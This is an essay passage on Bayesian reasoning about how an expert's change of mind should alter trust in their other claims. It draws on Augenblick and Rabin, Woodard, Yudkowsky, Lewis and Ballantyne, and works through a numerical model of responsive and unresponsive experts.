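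The same reasoning limits how far a piece of evidence can move someone who expected it. If an expert thought it at least 50% likely that AI would be this good by now, then learning that it is this good can at most double their credence in catastrophe. An expert who says that progress was on trend, but that watching it took them from 1% to 50%, is describing an inconsistent earlier view. It is therefore worth asking experts who change their minds how much the evidence surprised them.

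### Movement and uncertainty

The p/q bound concerns one rise to one level. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a rule for the whole course of someone's credence, including its reversals. They measure movement by squaring each change and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero when someone is certain. Their result is that, for a Bayesian,

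expected total movement = expected reduction in uncertainty.

If the question will eventually be settled, no uncertainty will remain, so the expected movement is p(1 − p), where p is the starting credence.

In one of their examples, a coin is tossed twice, and the credence that both tosses will land heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the credence falls to zero and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the credence rises to 50%, and the second toss then moves it to 100% or zero. Either way, the total movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

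For a single step from credence p to credence p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). A Bayesian's expected p′ is p, so this difference is zero on average, both for each step and for the sum of all steps. If someone's movement consistently exceeds their reduction in uncertainty, they are moving back towards 50% more often than they should.

An expert who starts at 1% should expect a total movement of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. A single jump to 50% produces a movement of 0.49², or about 0.24, which is 24 times as much, and the expert is still unsure afterwards. The table applies both rules to several changes of view.

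| First credence | Later credence | Highest chance of ever getting there | Movement in a single jump | Total movement expected at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 0.24 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 90% | 11% | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 40% | 60% | 67% | 0.04 | 0.24 |

A change of view counts against an expert according to how confident they were at first and how far they moved. Changing sides doesn't count against them in itself, since an expert who goes from 40% to 60% confidence in a claim has changed sides but done nothing unusual.

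The movement measure can be very low even when an expert's view changes a lot, if the change happens in small steps. An expert who goes from 1% to 50% in 49 steps of one percentage point has a total movement of only 0.0049, because the measure squares each step. Such a gradual climb need not be a sign of bad reasoning. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first, so an observer becomes slightly more confident in him each day that he doesn't make one. But someone who reasons well and starts at 1% still has at most a 2% chance of reaching 50%, however gradual the climb.

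Augenblick and Rabin also analyzed the probabilities that over three thousand forecasters gave to nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' movement was 20% greater than their reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved more than others on one event were likely to do so on other events, which suggests a stable individual trait. This supports treating one change of view as evidence about the expert's other claims, an inference that otherwise rests mainly on analogy. But the forecasters were revising probabilities on short-term questions, not publicly giving up a position, and moving too much is not the same as being inaccurate.

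Other people do much worse on this test. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied it to a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found that average movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty. Their simulations suggested that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain this.

People can also change their views too little. Augenblick and Rabin show that beliefs change too much when people overreact to new information or give too little weight to what they already knew, and too little when people underreact or have strong confirmation bias. An expert whose opinion stays perfectly steady on a question full of new evidence may therefore be reasoning as badly as one who keeps changing sides. However, Augenblick and Rabin also find that a single record of beliefs that change very little is hard to distinguish from a rational one.

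### From the bound to the expert

When an expert raises their probability for a claim from 1% to 50%, the most likely explanation is often that the 1% was overconfident. A calibrated expert will reach 50% on at most 2% of the claims they put at 1%. If an overconfident expert's "1%" claims actually come true 20% of the time, and the expert later learns to read the evidence properly, they could reach 50% on up to 40% of them.

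Even so, in a large field a few calibrated experts can be expected to change their minds this much. Imagine 950 calibrated experts and 50 overconfident ones, all of whom start out giving a claim a 1% chance of being true. Up to 19 of the calibrated experts and 20 of the overconfident ones could later reach 50%. About half of the converts would then have done nothing wrong, even though a calibrated expert makes such a change at most one time in fifty. Similarly, an expert who has confidently dismissed hundreds of claims should expect to reconsider a few of them. How much suspicion a convert deserves therefore depends partly on how common overconfidence is in the field.

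The bound is also hard to apply in practice because few experts ever stated a number. Someone who called an idea absurd in an interview may have meant 10% or 0.001%, and the bound gives very different results for the two. Stated numbers can mislead too. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pestered for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then correct themselves to one in 10⁴⁰. Formally, that change should have had a chance of less than one in a billion, but the person only made up two numbers. He takes this as a warning against using the arithmetic to score points.

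Many experts give dates rather than probabilities, as Hinton did in his earlier view that such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more. Augenblick and Rabin prove that one can't put a limit on how far a Bayesian's expected value can move without knowing how wide a range of outcomes they considered possible. An expert who thought machines might arrive at any time between next year and the next century can cut their average estimate by decades without having been overconfident. If the expert had ruled out anything before 2050, the same cut would be a serious failure. Listeners who heard only the average can't tell which of these happened.

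### Fickle experts

The case for lowering trust is stronger when an expert has changed their mind many times. *A Puzzle About Fickleness* (Woodard, 2020) compares two history enthusiasts who have studied the death of the aviator Amelia Earhart. Tom believes for the first half of June that she died in a plane crash, then reassesses the evidence and believes for the rest of the month that she died in Japanese captivity. Fran switches between the two theories every day. They have the same evidence throughout and are equally good at assessing it. Most people would accept it if Tom explained his change by saying that he thought it over again, but the same answer from Fran would leave them wondering why she keeps changing her mind.

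Suppose both move between 30% and 70% when they switch. Their initial uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and each switch adds 0.16. Tom's total of 0.16 is within what a Bayesian would expect. By the end of June, Fran has switched 29 times and her total is 4.64, about 22 times the expected amount. Someone who knew only their stated credences could therefore see that something was wrong with Fran's reasoning, but would have no such evidence about Tom's.

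Woodard explains Fran's fault as a failure to learn from her own history. After enough reversals, Fran has good evidence that she won't settle on an answer, which is in turn higher-order evidence that she is unreliable on the question. Woodard adds that counting reversals isn't enough. If the evidence is complicated, a person may notice something new each time, and each change may be an improvement. Other people change their minds without reconsidering, jumping between opinions as if they had tossed a coin, and Woodard thinks that doing this even once is a fault.

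Woodard's account gives little support for lowering trust after a single reversal. She says we often consider people who occasionally reconsider and change their minds more reliable than people who never do. She thinks we would hesitate to rely on a fickle person, either on the matter they keep changing their mind about or more generally. Her explanation better supports distrust on that matter alone. Fran's reversals show that she can't assess the evidence about Earhart, but that evidence may be unusually ambiguous, and she might be steady and accurate about the Second World War. A listener would need to see the same pattern on other questions before distrusting her more widely, though the forecasters' data suggest that the listener would often find it.

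### Zealous converts

Some converts have the opposite fault and become too attached to their new view. One possible cause is the self-licensing that DiPaolo describes, in which pride in past open-mindedness makes people less careful. He argues by analogy with research on moral behaviour, so his argument is a reason to watch for closed-mindedness in converts but does not show that most of them are closed-minded.

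Psychologists who study persuasion have found that the more thought goes into a new attitude, the longer it lasts, the better it resists challenge, and the more it guides later thinking. Because converts put effort into changing their minds, a convert to a mistaken view will be harder to correct than someone who picked it up casually, and may carry the mistake into other subjects.

An expert's change of view gives the most reason to lower trust in claims the expert makes afterward. An economist who comes to believe that central banks cause most recessions may begin to see their influence in housing, wages and elections. The economist's earlier work on wages is still as good as it was, but the later work may partly restate the new belief. If all of an expert's recent opinions support the new view, a listener should treat them as less independent of one another than they look.

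### When strong evidence has arrived

The bounds make large changes of credence rare, but such changes can occur when strong, unexpected evidence turns up. An expert who gave a result a 1% chance and then saw several laboratories replicate it should raise that estimate substantially.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) combined a controlled experiment with data from betting and financial markets, and found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If an expert's view changed greatly after weak evidence, such as one striking demonstration, a listener can reasonably suspect overreaction. A large change after strong evidence may be justified, and the colleagues who barely changed their views may be the ones who made the mistake. The listener therefore has to know how strong the evidence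 was, which is hard for a novice to judge.

Carlsmith also thinks people should generally expect new evidence to move them towards the truth. If a candidate is going to win, for example, the debates are more likely to go well than badly. So when someone who thinks a claim is false becomes steadily more inclined to believe it, he takes this as a warning sign that either the claim is true or the person is misreading the evidence.

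He allows an exception. Suppose people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. They will pass a sign after one mile only if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, although they will probably survive. Someone who considers advanced AI likely but probably safe can likewise expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches. But the passengers' estimate rises by only two percentage points, and the exception doesn't cover a jump to 50%.

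Evidence tends to favour the truth, which is a good reason to prefer the expert's new view to the old one. It is a weaker reason to trust the expert's other claims. The new view may be better because the expert finally considered evidence that was available all along. If so, the other claims may still contain the same kind of oversight.

Carlsmith nevertheless warns against giving consistency too much weight. A sceptic who begins to worry might hold their new estimate down because their old one implied that they would almost certainly never worry. He thinks the old estimate may have been wrong, and that it is best to say "oops" and move to whatever the evidence now supports. He says this of his own 5% estimate. He also thinks we should notice that people were wrong, without making fun of them for changing their minds.

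An expert's change of view may lower a listener's trust by revealing an error, but the expert made that error before admitting it. If the evidence that changed the expert's mind is good, colleagues who were just as confident in the old view made the same mistake, and those who still hold it have not yet corrected it. The listener has at least as much reason to lower trust in these colleagues.

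## The case for leaving trust nearly where it was

When an expert explains a change of mind, a listener who can follow the explanation may not need to know anything about the expert to judge it. Bolnick retracted his paper because its code was faulty. Anyone who can read the code can check that the result fails, however honest, vain or fickle Bolnick is.

### When the listener can judge the reasons

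The general argument comes from Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). In its example, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and an equally surprising one from a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Knowing only who is speaking, he sensibly gives the first claim a 90% chance of being true and the second 10%. Both speakers then present full technical cases, and Arthur understands them, checks the references and finds the cases equally good. The geologist now has at best a minor advantage. Credentials do not cancel out arguments in the same way, because if one speaker argues well and another badly, Arthur should still prefer the first after learning that their credentials are the same.

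Yudkowsky explains the difference with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In the language of probability theory, the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Yudkowsky draws a similar chain for experts:

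truth of the claim → quality of the arguments → the expert's belief.

True claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments tend to convince experts, so an expert's belief is a sign of truth. But the connection runs entirely through the arguments. For someone who knows them,

P(claim is true, given the arguments and the expert's belief) = P(claim is true, given the arguments).

An expert's former beliefs, like present ones, are only indirect evidence that good arguments exist. When Schöner heard that Rheticus had accepted Copernicus's theory, he had reason to think that there were strong arguments for it. Once he had read the explanation of why planets appear to move backwards, he could judge it for himself, and it would have been just as good coming from a lifelong Copernican. Woodard counts a change of mind as evidence that more evidence exists, but someone who has already seen that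 evidence learns nothing new from the change.

Yudkowsky thinks a listener can't ignore authority completely. A good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more from E. T. Jaynes, an authority on the subject, than the same statement from himself, although he has found an error in one of Jaynes's books. Converts may have a similar small advantage because they have defended both views.

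The argument helps a novice much less. Yudkowsky says that technical arguments are only "impressive noises" to a listener who can't understand them. Such a listener can't judge the expert's reasoning, so the expert's belief and its history are still informative. In the essay's comments, a reader whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin added that experts rarely present a full technical case to people who could follow it, and that the arguments they do present are often a small part of what convinced them. A well-informed listener therefore often can't assess all of the expert's reasons either.

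Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually give authority too much weight when they could partly evaluate the arguments. He made an exception for global warming, because so many observations bear on it that he thought people would do even worse trying to check the evidence themselves than trying to choose the right authority. Another commenter, writing 17 years later, thought partial evaluation was itself dangerous, because it may miss a flaw that ruins the argument and because popular cranks are good at persuading people who overestimate their own understanding. Novices who feel they have followed an expert's reasons for a change of view should therefore be careful. Watching how the expert's colleagues respond to those reasons can help somewhat.

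### One expert among many

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, thinks most people should watch the expert's colleagues anyway. His *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that our confidence in a claim should follow an idealized consensus of experts, and that our own impressions should count no more than those of any other equally well-informed person.

Lewis begins with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After telling each other all their reasons, Adam is 80% confident that a particular tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knows only that the two are equally reliable should say 60%. Over thousands of such disagreements, splitting the difference would produce smaller errors than always siding with one of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should split the difference too.

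If people's guesses scatter independently around the truth, the expected error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The average of 10 guesses has about a third of the expected error of a single guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth.

By this reasoning, one expert's change of mind should hardly matter. Suppose a listener follows the average of 100 equally good experts, and one of them goes from 10% to 90% confidence in a claim. The average rises by 0.8 percentage points. If the listener gives that expert ten times the weight of each of the others because of their eminence, the average rises by about 7 points. Lewis allows extra weight for superior experts, but he thinks even the world's leading authority should defer somewhat to the others.

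Experts who change their minds often believe they have noticed something their colleagues missed. Lewis advises them to publish the evidence. If other experts change their views too, the evidence was as strong as it seemed. If the others barely change their views, the person who published the evidence should think less of it, and so should a listener. Lewis admits that waiting for a consensus can do great harm, for example if it makes people slower to recognize the horror of slavery. He still thinks waiting is the better policy, because his general impression is that mavericks are more often wrong than right and that waves of mistaken sentiment are more common than real moral progress.

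Some changes of mind add no information. Suppose that, judging independently, Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40% likely. The average is 53%. If Beatrice moves to 60% out of respect for Adam and announces only that number, the average rises to 60% because it now counts part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis recommends that people distinguish what they believe from their own reading of the evidence from what they believe after considering everyone else's views, and that they usually publish the first. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who develops his own views independently of the consensus but says that an economist made dictator should follow it. When an expert announces a change of mind, a listener should ask which of these two beliefs has changed. If the expert has only started to give colleagues more weight, the listener may already have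 counted those colleagues' opinions.

Young, a writer on learning, recommends following the most common expert opinion, but warns that experts are better guides to what to believe than to how strongly to believe it. He is much more confident in basic physics than in basic nutrition, and would not be shocked by a reversal on whether saturated fat is linked to heart disease. An expert's reversal in a field like nutrition may therefore reflect weak evidence more than poor judgment.

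Oliver Habryka, who has worked on the design of online discussion platforms, accepts much of Lewis's philosophy but thinks that following it naively leads to bad decisions. In a 2018 debate, he and Lewis discussed how hard it is to decide who the experts are. On whether God exists, most people say yes and most philosophers say no, but most philosophers of religion say yes. Lewis conceded that listeners can choose whichever group gives the answer they want. Lewis's essay also gives an example from the early 1940s, when explosives experts would generally have denied that a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have predicted one. He suggests asking whether any explosives experts talked to the physicists and came to agree with them. Even on Lewis's account, a few converts can help a novice decide which group to follow.

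Habryka also objected to treating the average expert opinion as the best available guide, because some people reason far better than others. He would take into account that 70% of the professors in a field held some view about a country's weapons, but he might change his mind drastically if he learned that someone with a record of good judgement disagreed. He would rather find out how each expert reaches conclusions, which is rarely clear from published papers. Lewis replied that the average still does much better than most people's first impressions, and asked how carefully Habryka had checked the track records of the people he trusted.

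Habryka's objection matters here because a public change of mind is a rare chance to see how an expert reasons. Lewis's method combines the opinions of experts whose reliability the listener has already estimated, but it does not settle whether a retraction should change any of those estimates. The Edge contributor who treats belief as a matter of degree would also defer to better-informed people, or to a weighted average of experts when they disagree, but only if they are unbiased and giving their honest opinion. The contributor calls this a very big condition, and a retraction that harms the expert's own interests is some evidence that the expert meets it.

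### Pauling and the limits of expertise

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his activism against atomic weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. According to Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, researchers tested high doses and concluded that they did neither, and the medical establishment dismissed Pauling as a crackpot. Pauling accused the establishment of fraud and careless science. Companies that made vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign.

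Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for people like Pauling, who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. On his account, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Someone can have both and still be wrong. Ballantyne says Newton was an expert on the physics of his day even though many of his views were mistaken. So a retraction does not by itself show that the person was never an expert.

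Suppose Pauling had accepted the medical studies and withdrawn his claims about vitamin C. Chemists would have had little reason to doubt his chemistry, because the evidence for it would have been as good as before. But admitting a mistake would not have given him a medical researcher's knowledge, so patients would still have had little reason to trust his next medical theory.

Trespassing is harder to notice when a question belongs to several fields. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, takes evidence and skills from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who answers confidently without knowing the other fields is trespassing too. Ballantyne thinks a geologist who recognizes this has higher-order evidence and a reason to be less confident, unless the geologist has a good defence. He expects many trespassers to reply that their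 skills transfer to the other field, so he examines research on when skills transfer.

In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target that appeared out of position because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned about refraction needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had not. The new task closely resembled the old one, and skills transfer less reliably between tasks that look different. In another study, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same structure. People also apply familiar skills where they make no sense. When researchers told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number, including a boy who answered 36 and explained that he "only had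 to add".

This research gives less reason to expect that an expert who has changed their mind well on one question will reason equally well about others. Changing your mind well often involves considering both sides and looking for alternative explanations, but Ballantyne argues that people can't do either properly without knowing the field. A chemist may be excellent at finding weak points in a chemical theory and still miss an obvious objection to a medical one.

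The main objection is that some habits of reasoning are useful almost everywhere. Habryka cites superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, who often predict political events better than specialists do. They read widely and apply general rules of good reasoning. He would also trust a modern physicist who has helped construct only one building over a builder from before structural theory who has constructed many by trial and error. The physicist, he argues, would do better on the next building because he understands the forces involved. Lewis doubts that general skills apply so widely. He points out that superforecasters learn some background before they predict, and that outstanding chess players are not necessarily outstanding at Go.

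One of Ballantyne's own examples gives the objection some support. The psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high school seniors to explain events at the Battle of Lexington from fragmentary, inconsistent documents. Specialists in American history did better than the other historians, but the historians as a group did better than the students. All the historians examined each witness's perspective and intentions, whereas the students relied on their own experience. But the historians were still doing history, so their success is weaker evidence about a chemist who turns to medicine.

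Other writers think Ballantyne is too strict. A critic in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The forum post *in defense of linus pauling* says that in weak fields such as nutrition and psychology, a clever outsider is often more correct than the specialists, though it doesn't recommend Pauling's doses. If that is right, eminence in a strong field may be a reason to trust someone in a weak one. But listeners who can't judge a field's claims will also struggle to judge whether the field is weak, and Ballantyne warns that even researchers are often too quick to dismiss fields they don't work in.

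In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers, experts who make claims outside their own field, have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognize. But they think this isn't enough to justify trespassing, because trespassers must also know how and to whom they should defer. Experts who gave up a view because better-informed people corrected them have shown that they can defer well, and may do so again in an unfamiliar field. This is a modest reason to trust them outside their own field more than someone who, like Pauling, accuses the specialists of fraud.

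### What follows for the expert's other claims

The arguments from published reasons and from the number of experts mainly concern the new view. If an oncologist explains why she has given up on a drug, informed readers can judge that drug without relying on her. They still have to rely on her about the drugs she did not discuss, unless they consult other oncologists. Her change of mind does not make consulting them any more advisable than it already was.

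Only the argument that expertise is narrow bears directly on how far an expert's change of view should affect trust in her other claims. It gives the most reason to leave trust unchanged when those claims depend on different evidence and skills from the view she revised. Some of them may still belong to the same discipline as that view, because Ballantyne defines a field by a set of questions, and that set can be very small. Hinton's estimate of when machines would surpass people depended on more than knowledge of how neural networks learn, so he could be wrong about the date and still understand the networks correctly.

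But the same bad habit can cause errors in several fields. Lewis quotes the novelist Michael Crichton on a reader who finds a newspaper article about a familiar subject full of mistakes, then turns the page and trusts the paper's reporting on Palestine. Lewis thinks such cases suggest similar mistakes elsewhere, especially if experts on other subjects have found them too. An expert who withdraws a claim because they relied on a careless method may have used it in other fields, and listeners should trust the expert's claims in those fields less until the expert has rechecked them.

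## Calculating what one change of view says about the other claims

Careful experts change their minds more often than careless ones in some situations and less often in others. A listener who knows which situation applies can work out how much a change of view should raise or lower trust in the expert's other claims. The model below shows how, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured.

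### Two types of expert

Suppose that some experts are responsive to evidence. They notice when the evidence on a question shifts and revise their views to match, and their other claims are right 80% of the time. The remaining experts are unresponsive. Their views change for reasons that have little to do with evidence, and their other claims are right 55% of the time. A listener can't tell the two types apart, but starts out 70% confident that a particular expert is responsive. The listener should therefore expect the expert's other claims to be right

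0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 55% = 72.5%

of the time. This expected accuracy is the trust that the listener should place in a claim the expert has not revised.

Now imagine 1,000 experts like this one, 700 of them responsive and 300 unresponsive, who all hold the same view.

In Case A, strong new evidence against the view has appeared. Each responsive expert has a 60% chance of changing sides, since some will not have seen the evidence yet, and each unresponsive expert has a 20% chance. On average, 480 experts change sides, of whom 420 are responsive and 60 are unresponsive. A listener who learns that an expert has changed sides should therefore be 87.5% confident that the expert is responsive. The expected accuracy of that expert's other claims rises to 76.9%.

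In Case B, no new evidence has appeared. Responsive experts now have only a 5% chance of changing their view, consistent with the p/q bound, which makes large changes rare for calibrated people. Unresponsive experts still have a 20% chance, because they don't change their views in response to evidence. The converts are 35 responsive experts and 60 unresponsive ones, so confidence that a convert is responsive falls to 36.8% and expected accuracy falls to 64.2%.

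In Case C, the change brings a reward such as money or popularity. Woodard calls this kind of change "Belief Because Benefit". If 60% of each type change sides, the converts are 420 responsive experts and 180 unresponsive ones. That means 70% of the converts are responsive, the same share as before, so trust shouldn't change. If 80% of the unresponsive experts changed sides for the reward instead, expected accuracy would fall slightly, to 70.9%.

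Woodard contrasts it with "Belief Despite Cost". Suppose strong evidence has appeared, but anyone who accepts it will lose friends or funding, so only 30% of responsive experts and 3% of unresponsive ones change sides. Of the 219 converts, 210 are responsive, and expected accuracy rises to 79.0%.

| Situation | Responsive experts who change | Unresponsive experts who change | Expected accuracy after a change | Expected accuracy after no change |
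|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: strong new evidence | 60% | 20% | 76.9% | 68.5% |
| Case B: nothing new | 5% | 20% | 64.2% | 73.4% |
| Case C: the change pays | 60% | 60% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Strong evidence, costly change | 30% | 3% | 79.0% | 70.7% |

Whether trust rises, falls or stays the same depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is 3 in Case A, one quarter in Case B and 1 in Case C. The size of the change also depends on how different the two types of expert are. Expected accuracy can't go above 80% or below 55%, however strong the evidence about the expert's type, so a listener who starts at 72.5% has more room to lose trust than to gain it.

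It can be hard to tell whether a change of view harmed or rewarded the expert. Bennington discusses the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who has suggested that a piece of an alien craft may be orbiting Jupiter. Loeb risks his reputation and attracts criticism, but a radical theory also attracts attention. Bennington isn't sure that Loeb ever thought otherwise, so he may not be a convert. With the numbers above, a listener who considers only the harm would put a convert's expected accuracy at 79.0%, and one who thinks the reward mostly attracts unresponsive experts would put it at 70.9%.

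### What happens to experts who stand still

In Case A, 520 of the 1,000 experts don't change their view. Of these, 280 are responsive and 240 are not. The listener's confidence that any one of them is responsive should therefore fall from 70% to 53.8%, and the expected accuracy of that expert's other claims should fall from 72.5% to 68.5%.

An expert's change of mind can raise a listener's trust only if keeping the same view in that situation would lower it. The listener expected the whole group to average 72.5% accuracy, and learning who changed sides can't alter that average. If expected accuracy rises to 76.9% for the 480 experts who changed sides, it must fall to 68.5% for the other 520.

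The same rule kept the average of the walker's possible credences in rain at 20%. Carlsmith calls it "Yes requires the possibility of no." He recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort. A listener who admires some experts for changing their minds and others for standing firm against the same evidence is making a similar mistake.

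When nothing new has appeared, an expert who changes their view loses 8.3 percentage points of expected accuracy, but one who keeps theirs gains only 0.9, because nearly everyone keeps their view.

An expert who keeps their view may still have thought hard about the new evidence. According to a story that Woodard calls apocryphal, the philosopher A. J. Ayer said that his second thoughts on existentialism were the same as his first. Woodard thinks it matters whether someone has genuinely reconsidered, and a listener can look for signs of that. Suppose that, among the experts who keep their view in Case A, 75% of the responsive ones publish a detailed reply to the new evidence and only 25% of the unresponsive ones do. An expert who keeps their view and publishes a reply then has an expected accuracy of 74.4%, higher than at the start. One who keeps their view without replying drops to 62.0%,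 so the experts who lose trust are mainly those who ignore the evidence.

### When the old view was wrong

Suppose the listener learns not only that the expert changed sides, but also that the old view, which the expert had stated confidently, was wrong. Responsive experts make such errors with probability 0.2 and unresponsive ones with probability 0.45. Within each type, experts who were wrong are as likely to change sides as those who were right.

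Of the 1,000 experts, 140 responsive ones and 135 unresponsive ones were wrong. In Case A, 84 of those responsive experts and 27 of the unresponsive ones change sides. An expert who was wrong and changed sides is therefore 75.7% likely to be responsive, which gives an expected accuracy of 73.9%. Learning that the expert was wrong cancels most of the trust gained from the change of view, but the listener should still trust the expert slightly more than at the start. In Case B, only 7 of the responsive experts who were wrong change sides, along with 27 of the unresponsive ones, and expected accuracy falls to 60.1%.

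At least for the responsive type, it is unrealistic to assume that experts who were wrong are no more likely to change their view than experts who were right. But the results stay the same if 0.6 and 0.2 are the chances of changing among experts who were wrong.

In this model, an admitted error divides the odds that an expert is responsive by 2.25, the ratio of the two error rates (0.45 / 0.2). The change of mind raises trust overall only if responsive experts are more than 2.25 times as likely as unresponsive ones to make it. If nearly everyone in the field made the same error, the two error rates would be closer together, and a smaller difference in how often the two groups change their minds would be enough to raise trust.

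A listener should not count the error twice. Suppose Ann and Ben follow the same expert. Ann already knew that the old view was wrong and had lowered her expected accuracy to 67.7%, because 140 of the 275 experts who were wrong are responsive. Ben learns about the error from the retraction. In Case A, they should both end at 73.9%, so Ann's trust rises by 6.2 points and Ben's by 1.4. If Ann lowered her trust again on hearing the expert admit the error, she would end at 69.5%. That is lower than her estimate before she knew of any error, even though the retraction should have made her trust the expert more.

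*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) works out a general form of this rule for sources of uncertain reliability. Because each report may pass on evidence from earlier reports, a Bayesian counts each distinct piece of evidence only once. Two separate errors count separately, but a retraction, the newspaper stories about it and a critic's reminder a year later may all concern one error.

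Ann and Ben now have the same opinion of the expert and differ only in when they learned about the mistake. But they could easily think they disagree about whether retractions should raise trust, because Ann would say her opinion of the expert has risen a lot, while Ben would say the retraction barely made a difference.

### Not knowing which situation applies

A novice often can't tell whether strong new evidence has appeared. Bennington mentions the physicist Richard Muller, a former climate sceptic who came to accept that warming is real and that humans are its main cause. Someone who reads about his change of view in a newspaper may not know whether new data or old studies persuaded him.

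Let s be the probability, before the listener hears of the change, that strong new evidence has appeared. Leaving aside the news of any error, a responsive expert then changes with probability

0.6s + 0.05(1 − s),

and an unresponsive one with probability 0.2 either way. The two are equal when s is about 27%. If the listener thinks that strong new evidence was more likely than that, the change should raise trust, and if less likely, it should lower trust. At 50%, expected accuracy goes up to 74.8%.

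The threshold is below half because responsive experts in this model are so likely to change sides when strong new evidence appears. If only 30% of them did, s would have to be above 60%. A field's recent history can help a novice estimate s. New evidence is more likely in a field that has just acquired a new instrument or finished a large trial than in one where scholars still argue over the same few documents.

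The change is also evidence that something new has turned up, as Woodard pointed out. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that strong new evidence exists should raise that to 83% after hearing of the change. Putting this 83% back into the formula as s would count the change twice and give 86% confidence that the expert is responsive, when the correct figure is 79%.

### Judging the expert by the new view

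The model so far leaves out the listener's own opinion of the disputed claim, but other models give it a large role. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) treat people as judging a source by its message as well as a message by its source.

The philosopher Erik Olsson's version appears in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019). Instead of two types, the listener considers a whole range of possible reliabilities, including sources that are wrong more often than right. When the source asserts a claim that the listener already finds likely, the listener's trust goes up, and when the source asserts an unlikely one, it goes down. For a listener who gives a claim probability P, the support that an assertion of it lends to a reliability of x is proportional to

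x × P + (1 − x) × (1 − P).

For the two types here, this rule lowers trust after a simple reversal. Suppose a listener with no opinion on a claim, at 50%, hears the expert assert it. The listener's credence rises to 72.5%, and trust in the expert stays the same because neither answer would have been surprising. A year later the expert denies the claim. The listener had given the denial only a 27.5% chance of being right, so the expert's expected accuracy falls to 71.0%, and credence in the claim returns to 50%.

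New evidence affects Olsson's calculation only by changing the listener's own belief. If the listener had read the evidence and reached 70% confidence in the new view before the expert spoke, the change of view would raise the expert's expected accuracy to 73.4%. A novice who can't read the evidence won't have gained that confidence beforehand, and so will tend to distrust experts who change their views, even when they are right.

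The same problem is sharper in Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, where a source is either always right or answers at random. A listener might be 70% confident that a source is always right, then hear it assert something they give a 10% chance of being true. If a random source would assert it half the time, the listener's confidence in the source should drop to 32%. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, people revised their trust in ways that supported this model.

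It is reasonable to trust someone less for saying something very implausible. But when an expert changes their view, the new view will often seem implausible to people who learned the old one from that same expert. If their doubts come mainly from the expert's earlier testimony, they are using the expert's old opinion as a reason to distrust the expert.

### Starting from high or low trust

As with Putnam's honesty, a listener who already respects an expert learns less from a good change of mind. If the listener is initially 95% confident that the expert is responsive, expected accuracy starts at 78.8%. A change after strong new evidence raises it by only 0.8 percentage points, while a change when nothing new has appeared lowers it by 3.1. If the listener is initially 30% confident, the first change raises expected accuracy by 6.6 points and the second lowers it by 5.1. A well-timed change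 of mind therefore raises trust most in experts whom people doubted, while an eminent expert can lose more trust by changing views than they can gain.

A good reputation protects against weak signs of trouble, since the expert who starts at 95% loses only 3.1 points, compared with 8.3 for an expert who starts at 70%. It gives no such protection against a very clear sign. If the listener learns something that is 200 times as likely to be true of an unresponsive expert as of a responsive one, the expert who started at 95% loses about 22 points and the one who started at 70% loses about 17. The economist Alessandro Bonatti, who has studied what happens to scientists after journals retract their papers, told MIT News that eminent scientists lose more standing after a clear signal of misconduct because they had more to begin with.

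### Experts who know that people are watching

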